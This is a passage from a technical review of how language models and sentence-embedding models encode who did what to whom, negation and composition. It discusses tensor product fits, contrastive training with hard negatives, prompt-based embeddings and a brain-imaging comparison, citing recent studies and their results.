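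A decoder often processes a word before its role is clear. "The doctor" could continue with "helped the lawyer" or "was helped by the lawyer", so the decoder has to encode the doctor's role in the vectors of later words.

### Meaning or only ordered words

Anyone who knows English can work out who helped whom from an ordered list of words, but the list itself doesn't represent those roles. The full-stop results are largely compatible with such a list. Word positions fitted better than syntax, and the new transformers rebuilt simple sentences perfectly even from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. A list would also handle paraphrases badly, because "The lawyer was helped by the doctor" puts both nouns in different places from the active version, although their roles in the event are the same.

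The evidence from GPT-OSS goes further, because the researchers compared edits that move a word by the same distance but change the structure in different ways. For example, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place in both of these pairs:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

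If the edits worked only on positions, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. McCoy and colleagues tried both combinations as GPT-OSS changed sentences to the passive or the present tense.

| Sentences with | Accuracy with the matching edit | Accuracy with the other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 0.94–1.00 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Relative clauses | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.61 |

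Position alone therefore can't explain the edits' success, although the higher figures for relative clauses suggest that it has some influence. GPT-OSS's representations must include some syntax.

The language tasks don't separate syntax from meaning. Their main clauses were all active, so the grammatical subject was always the one who acted. In a passive sentence, the subject is the one acted upon. One could test which roles are closer to what the model encodes by fitting the formula to a mix of active and passive sentences, once with "subject" and "object" and once with "the one who acted" and "the one acted upon". The rewriting tasks also don't require understanding, since someone could turn "The florp helped the blick" into the passive without knowing what a florp is.

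### Finding a fact by its place in a list

When a text contains several facts, a model also has to connect each person to the right fact. After "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", a model could answer "What does Bob eat?" by using either Bob's name or the fact's position in the text. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models mostly use the position.

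Zhou measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob. The hypothesis is that, in a layer past the middle of the network, this hidden state is approximately

$$h(C, q) \approx c_C + a_p$$

where $c_C$ depends on the context and $a_p$ depends only on whether the question is about the first fact, the second or a later one. Switching from the first fact to the second then always adds $a_2 - a_1$, whatever the names are. If Bob's fact comes first instead, switching from Alice to Bob should have the opposite effect. In the three models, the average change for new names had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.93 with the change measured on other examples. Reversing the facts gave cosines between −0.82 and −0.93.

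A further test separated the order of the facts from the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the hidden state was closer to the one typical of the fact's position than to the one typical of the name's position. For facts like "Alice loves Bob", the hidden state depended on which fact the question was about and on whether it asked who loves or who is loved.

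Zhou also added the average change to the hidden state for questions about new lists of four facts. If the question was about the first person, adding $a_2 - a_1$ should make the model answer with the second person's food. Across all switches between facts, this worked 84.1% of the time for Qwen, 53.9% for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the intended answer. Using the full change the model itself would make, instead of the average, worked in 92% to 97% of cases, so the average leaves out much of that change, especially in Llama.

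These results suggest that the last hidden state first holds something like an address, and that the model then reads the content from the fact itself. A model that works this way could answer who helped whom without a single vector for the whole sentence's meaning. However, a list of similar facts suits this strategy unusually well. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the success rates were only 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%.

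### Roles in sentence vectors

Many applications need a single vector for each sentence. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the tensor product formula to such vectors, using sentences like "the actor will see the chef" built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in the vectors from three models designed to represent whole texts. It explained over 60% of the variance in the vectors for full stops in three general language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this fit is worse because training never explicitly optimised the full stop to represent a sentence.

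Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to explain why linear probes work. A probe that identifies the subject could be unbinding, that is, reversing the map $W$, applying the vector $u$ for the subject role and comparing the result with each word's vector. They built probes this way from the fitted formula, and the accuracy of these probes largely matched that of ordinary trained probes. The subject and object probes used the same word vectors and differed only in $u$.

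The formula also predicts that replacing one subject with another adds the same vector regardless of the rest of the sentence. In ModernBERT, one of the three models for whole texts, the vector differences from such replacements had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the formula's predictions.

A good fit on these sentences does not by itself show binding. The sentences all have the same structure, so a list of 159 separate vectors, one for each word in each role, would fit at least as well. Zhang and McCoy found better evidence in a smaller experiment, where they withheld some word-role pairs and the formula generalised to them.

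A sentence vector can also contain complete information about roles while its cosine hardly reflects them. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1), and again leave out the verb. If the two role vectors have the same length, the cosine between the two sentences is simply the cosine between the roles:

$$\cos(T_{\text{cats chase dogs}},\, T_{\text{dogs chase cats}}) = \cos(r_{\text{subject}},\, r_{\text{object}})$$

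With perpendicular roles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vectors for a sentence and its reversal have a cosine of 0. With the roles (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the cosine is 0.98, but unbinding still recovers both words exactly. A probe could therefore identify the subject perfectly even when the two sentences have almost the same vector. Including the verb would make the sentences more similar in both cases.

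### A comparison with brain activity

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, tested whether sentences with similar vectors also produce similar brain responses. They scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences, divided into six groups of 18. The sentences within each group shared many words. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", versions with added details or substituted words, and versions with the nouns' roles swapped, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

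They used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain's responses with four approaches:

- *Word average:* the mean of fixed word vectors, which ignores word order.
- *Transformers:* sentence vectors from five transformers, with the five correlations averaged.
- *Meaning graph:* a diagram of how the concepts in a sentence relate, scored by how many connections two diagrams share.
- *Role comparison:* separate word vectors for the one who acts, the one acted upon and six other roles, compared role by role. This resembles comparing tensor product representations with perpendicular roles.

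The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs within groups, where vocabulary is least useful. The brain figures are for regions that process language. The human ratings come from 502 other people, who judged how similar the sentences were in meaning.

| Approach | Brain activity | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Meaning graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
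| Role comparison | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that sentence pairs a model scored as more similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. The word average and the transformers gave sentences with exchanged roles about the same scores as sentences with added or substituted words, while the other two approaches scored the sentences with exchanged roles lower. Fodor and colleagues had predicted that role comparison would match the brain best and the word average worst of the three approaches that don't use graphs. Across all 5,778 pairs, every approach correlated positively with brain activity, and the correlations differed much less because vocabulary alone distinguishes most of those sentences.

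The results concern distances between sentence vectors, and Fodor and colleagues stress that transformers may still represent roles. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the 918 pairs directly, its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.838, higher than any approach in the table. GPT-4, itself a transformer, also identified the roles used in the role comparison.

The reviewers for the journal *eLife* had several reservations. One reviewer pointed out that a transformer did best when the comparison included all the sentences, and that transformers predicted human ratings at least as well as the other approaches. The reviewer also noted that the models of structure matched brain activity most clearly in the visual cortex, and that the match elsewhere weakened after a correction for visual responses. Some of the match could therefore reflect how the sentences look on a screen. Fodor and colleagues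 report that the ranking of the four approaches stayed the same after this correction.

The meaning graphs correlated positively with brain activity under one similarity measure but did much worse under another. Another reviewer would have preferred pairs that differed in only one respect, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". Fodor and colleagues answered that they wanted more natural sentences and a wider range of changes.

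Most puzzlingly, the human ratings themselves had almost no correlation with brain activity on the 918 pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Without a better explanation, a low correlation with brain activity is weak evidence that a model misrepresents meaning, since people's own judgments of meaning had a low correlation too.

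## What training for sentence similarity changes

Embedding models, which most semantic search uses, get further training that directly rewards them for placing paraphrases close together. Next-token training doesn't directly reward this. Developers usually start with a trained language model, pool its token vectors into one vector per sentence, and adjust the weights until similar texts have similar vectors.

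### The contrastive loss

Tehenan describes the usual training objective, a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. For a sentence $x$, a similar text $x^{+}$ (the positive) and some other texts $x_j^{-}$ (the negatives), a common version is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(x,\, x^{+})/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(x,\, x^{+})/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\,\text{sim}(x,\, x_j^{-})/\tau}}$$

Here sim is usually the cosine, and the temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between cosines. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of all the candidates. The negatives are often the other texts in the same training batch.

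Suppose $x$ is "The doctor helped the lawyer", the positive is "The attorney got help from the physician", and the only negative is "The train was late". With $\tau = 0.05$, the loss falls as the paraphrase moves closer and the unrelated sentence moves away:

| Cosine with the paraphrase | Cosine with the unrelated sentence | Probability of picking the paraphrase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
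| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the loss is 0.02, so training has almost nothing left to correct, even if "The lawyer helped the doctor" has a cosine of 0.98 with the original. Adding that sentence to the negatives would raise the loss to 3.63, and training would then reduce its similarity to the original. Negatives that closely resemble the original are called hard negatives.

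### Training pairs decide what counts as similar

Tehenan argues that this training makes the dot product of two sentence vectors approximate the sentences' pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur as a pair than chance would predict. Similarity therefore depends on which texts the developers paired. If they pair questions with answers, the vector for "Who helped the lawyer?" will be near the vector for "The doctor helped the lawyer", although the sentences don't mean the same thing.

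*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training pairs matter. The study took an encoder already trained on a billion sentence pairs and trained it further on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and dictionary definitions. Some versions also trained on hard negatives made by simple rules, such as inserting "not" into a definition. The first three rows of the table give the probability that a correct definition scores higher than an altered one, where 0.5 is chance. The last row gives the share of terms whose definition was among the ten closest.

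| Test | Before | Positive pairs only | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or negated definition | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.984 |
| Correct definition or one for a different type of thing | 0.453 | 0.472 | 0.976 |
| Correct definition or one with an antonym | 0.894 | 0.946 | 0.964 |
| Finding the definition | 0.552 | 0.657 | 0.651 |

After training on a billion sentence pairs, the encoder was still no better than chance at rejecting negated definitions, and training on millions of synonyms barely helped. Training on hard negatives nearly solved the problem but did not make definitions easier to find. However, the same rules produced the training and test negatives, so the encoder may have learned to reject definitions with an added "not" rather than to represent what the "not" applies to.

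The synonyms and definitions also helped with some types of phrases and hurt with others. For phrases like "red car", the encoder ranked the expected paraphrase first 40% of the time, up from 33%. For phrases like "electric car", where the reader has to infer how the two words relate, the rate fell from 36% to 19%. These scores understate the encoder's ability, because each phrase had only one accepted answer. For example, "filthy temple" counted as an error for "dirty temple" because the expected answer was "not clean temple".

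### Asking for the meaning in one word

Researchers can also get much better sentence vectors from a decoder without changing its weights. The most common method puts the sentence in a prompt that ends by asking what it "means in one word", then takes the hidden state at the position where the answer would begin. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second vector from the same sentence with its words in reverse order, such as "lawyer the helped doctor The", and averages the two.

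They compared the cosines between the resulting vectors with human ratings on seven datasets, including the STS Benchmark and SICK-R. The table gives the average correlations for Llama 2 7B.

| Sentence vector | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Last token, no prompt | 0.319 |
| Mean of tokens, no prompt | 0.471 |
| One-word prompt | 0.749 |
| One-word prompt, words reversed | 0.713 |
| One-word prompt, words shuffled | 0.657 |
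| Average of original and shuffled | 0.767 |
| Average of original and reversed | 0.787 |

On 32 other tasks, such as search and clustering, adding the reversed text raised the average score from 44.6 to 49.9 out of 100. In ten other models, it raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.02 to 0.05. Lin and colleagues note that the method doesn't match dedicated embedding models.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering*, instead use a second prompt that asks for the sentence's irrelevant information. In an early layer, they take what attention gathers at the last position under the ordinary prompt and subtract what it gathers there under the second prompt. They then rescale the result and run the rest of the model. On the same seven datasets, they reported a rise from 0.700 to 0.753 for the one-word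 prompt, but a rise of less than 0.01 for two stronger prompts.

Most of the larger gain probably came from the choice of layer. The 0.700 figure came from an earlier paper. Lin and colleagues got 0.749 with the same prompt by taking the vector from layer 27, which Cheng, Wang and colleagues also used. That leaves a gain of only about 0.004 from the subtraction.

### What the last token leaves out

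In a decoder, adding the words "means in one word" after a sentence can't change the sentence's hidden states. The information about the sentence that reaches the prompt's last token must therefore already be in those hidden states. Without the prompt, some of it may never reach the sentence's last token, or may reach it in a form that barely affects cosine similarity.

Lin and colleagues attribute the gain from reversal to the mask, since "doctor" can draw on "lawyer" only in the reversed text. If this missing context were the main problem, repeating the sentence, as Springer and colleagues did, should help too. But in their tests on Llama 2 7B, repetition raised the correlation only from 0.749 to 0.752.

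Shuffling the words improved results about half as much as reversing them did, and about two-thirds as much on the other 32 tasks. Much of the benefit therefore comes from averaging two vectors with different errors. Averaging vectors from two different prompts helped much less, probably because those vectors were too alike (their CKA scores were above 0.9). The idea that the last token holds a noisy summary of the sentence fits these results at least as well as the idea that it lacks a specific part of the sentence's meaning.

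A one-word summary can also omit who did what to whom. "Help" would suit both "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor." The hidden state that produces the word can contain more information than the word itself, but comparing it with human ratings barely tests whether it does, because the correlation was still 0.657 when the words were shuffled.

### Embedding models and base models

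Earlier results showed that the middle layers of untuned models often give the most useful sentence vectors. But in the encoder that Mohr and colleagues started with, the last layer was by far the best at matching paraphrases, even before they trained it further. That layer was also much less anisotropic, with an average cosine of 0.15 between random texts, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in layers 5 to 11. One would expect this if the contrastive loss, which applies to the final sentence vector, reorganises the layers that next-token training would otherwise adapt to prediction.

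In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) compared 25 embedding models with six base language models, using texts from 30 tasks. They measured how many of a text's nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer to the next, and how much this overlap rises between the first and last third of the layers. They also found the depth at which the main directions of variation change course most sharply.

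| Type of model | Rise in neighbour overlap | Depth of the sharpest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding models built on encoders | 0.015 | 56% |
| Embedding models built on decoders | 0.144 | 89% |
| Base language models | 0.121 | 78% |

On both measures, embedding models built on decoders are more like base models than like embedding models built on encoders. The effects of architecture and original training therefore seem to persist after training for sentence similarity. On another measure, the main directions moved about 12 units per layer in both kinds of embedding model, compared with about 8 in base models. But this distance tends to grow with the number of directions compared, which the researchers chose separately for each model and task.

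Jiang, Yang and Tam compared groups of different models, so size and training data could also explain the differences. Measuring the same model before and after contrastive training would isolate the effect of that training.

### Combining concepts

A systematic representation should let researchers predict the vector for a new combination of concepts from the vectors for other combinations. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, using 2,458 requests such as "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?", labelled with concepts like genre, theatre name and location. They averaged the vectors of all requests with the same combination of concepts, which gave 90 averages. They then left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the rest, and added the vectors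 for the concepts in the left-out combination to predict its average.

The right combination was among the five closest to the prediction 59% of the time for a Sentence-BERT model, 57% for an OpenAI embedding model and 52% for Llama 2 7B, which had no training for sentence similarity. With shuffled labels, the figure was 4% to 5%. This kind of additive structure therefore doesn't depend on contrastive training. It may not depend on much training of any kind, because a BERT model scored 44% both with random weights and after a million training steps. Sentences about theatres share words, and even a random network gives similar vectors to texts that share words.

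Guo and colleagues also conclude that additive structure declines in the Sentence-BERT model's last layer, where the cosine between predicted and actual vectors dropped from 0.94 to 0.78. But the cosine dropped further with shuffled labels, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between real and shuffled labels grew. The lower cosines probably reflect lower anisotropy.

The 2025 paper *How Do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* tests single words and reports that vectors for invented compounds such as "zoodough" are as predictable from their parts as vectors for existing compounds. It attributes this to the architecture of embedding models. Another possible reason is that the tokenizer may split an unfamiliar compound into its parts.

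The best evidence on roles comes from an experiment by Zhang and McCoy, who fitted their formula without seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The formula still explained 95.1% of the variance in embedding models' vectors for sentences with these withheld pairs, compared with 97.3% for sentences with pairs it had been fitted on. Even so, the cosine similarity between vectors may hardly reflect the roles, as in the brain study by Fodor and colleagues.

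### Negation

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test of whether they place a sentence much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tests embedding models with controlled changes to a sentence's meaning. The models made errors in 29% of cases when the change was a negation, and in about 9% when it replaced a word with a more general one.

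The vectors do contain information about negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that a text-only embedding model separated captions like "X" from captions like "not X" along an axis of their own. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied text vectors from models trained to match captions with images. Adding "not" moved the vector in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different concepts. The shift was only 31% as long as the vector itself. If two vectors of length one are 0.31 apart, their cosine is

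$$1 - \frac{0.31^2}{2} \approx 0.95$$

so a probe could detect the negation while a search by cosine would mostly miss it.

It is also easier to record that a sentence contains a negation than to record what it negates. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that match descriptions with audio. In one of them, descriptions that named the same sounds but negated different ones had an average similarity of 0.90. "A dog barks, but there is no rain" and "It rains, but no dog barks" would be such a pair. This is a binding problem like the one with subjects and objects, and a single direction for "not" can't solve it.

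### Did the original model already represent the meaning?

A high score on human similarity ratings is weak evidence about whether a model represents the meaning of sentences. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) gave every token a random vector, combined these into sentence vectors and applied standard corrections. The resulting vectors scored close to BERT's on similarity ratings. Random vectors contain no information about what words mean, but they can show which words two sentences share.

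Prompting gives better evidence that much of the information predates contrastive training. With a prompt, Llama 2 7B reaches a correlation of 0.77 on the STS Benchmark, compared with 0.32 for the last token without a prompt, using the same weights. Nikolaev and Padó reached only 0.58 by training a linear map on last-token vectors from the original Llama 7B. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and the map had few training examples, but it suggests that the prompt makes the model gather information from earlier positions, as well as making that information easier to detect.

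Mohr and colleagues argue that training rearranges an existing space. In their main model, the average cosine between random texts fell from 0.126 to 0.012, while a measure of how many directions the vectors use stayed at about 247. But the vectors could encode different information in the same number of directions, and the starting model had already learned from a billion sentence pairs. The jump in their negation scores shows that the choice of negative training examples can determine whether two sentences end up close together, whatever the original language model represented.

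To help separate the two explanations, researchers could freeze a base model and train only a linear map on its sentence vectors, then train a full copy of the model with the same contrastive loss and test both versions on new paraphrases and role reversals. If the map did as well as full training, the original sentence vectors would already have contained the necessary information. If only full training worked, it must have changed what the sentence vector contains, perhaps by collecting information that the base model had stored at other positions.
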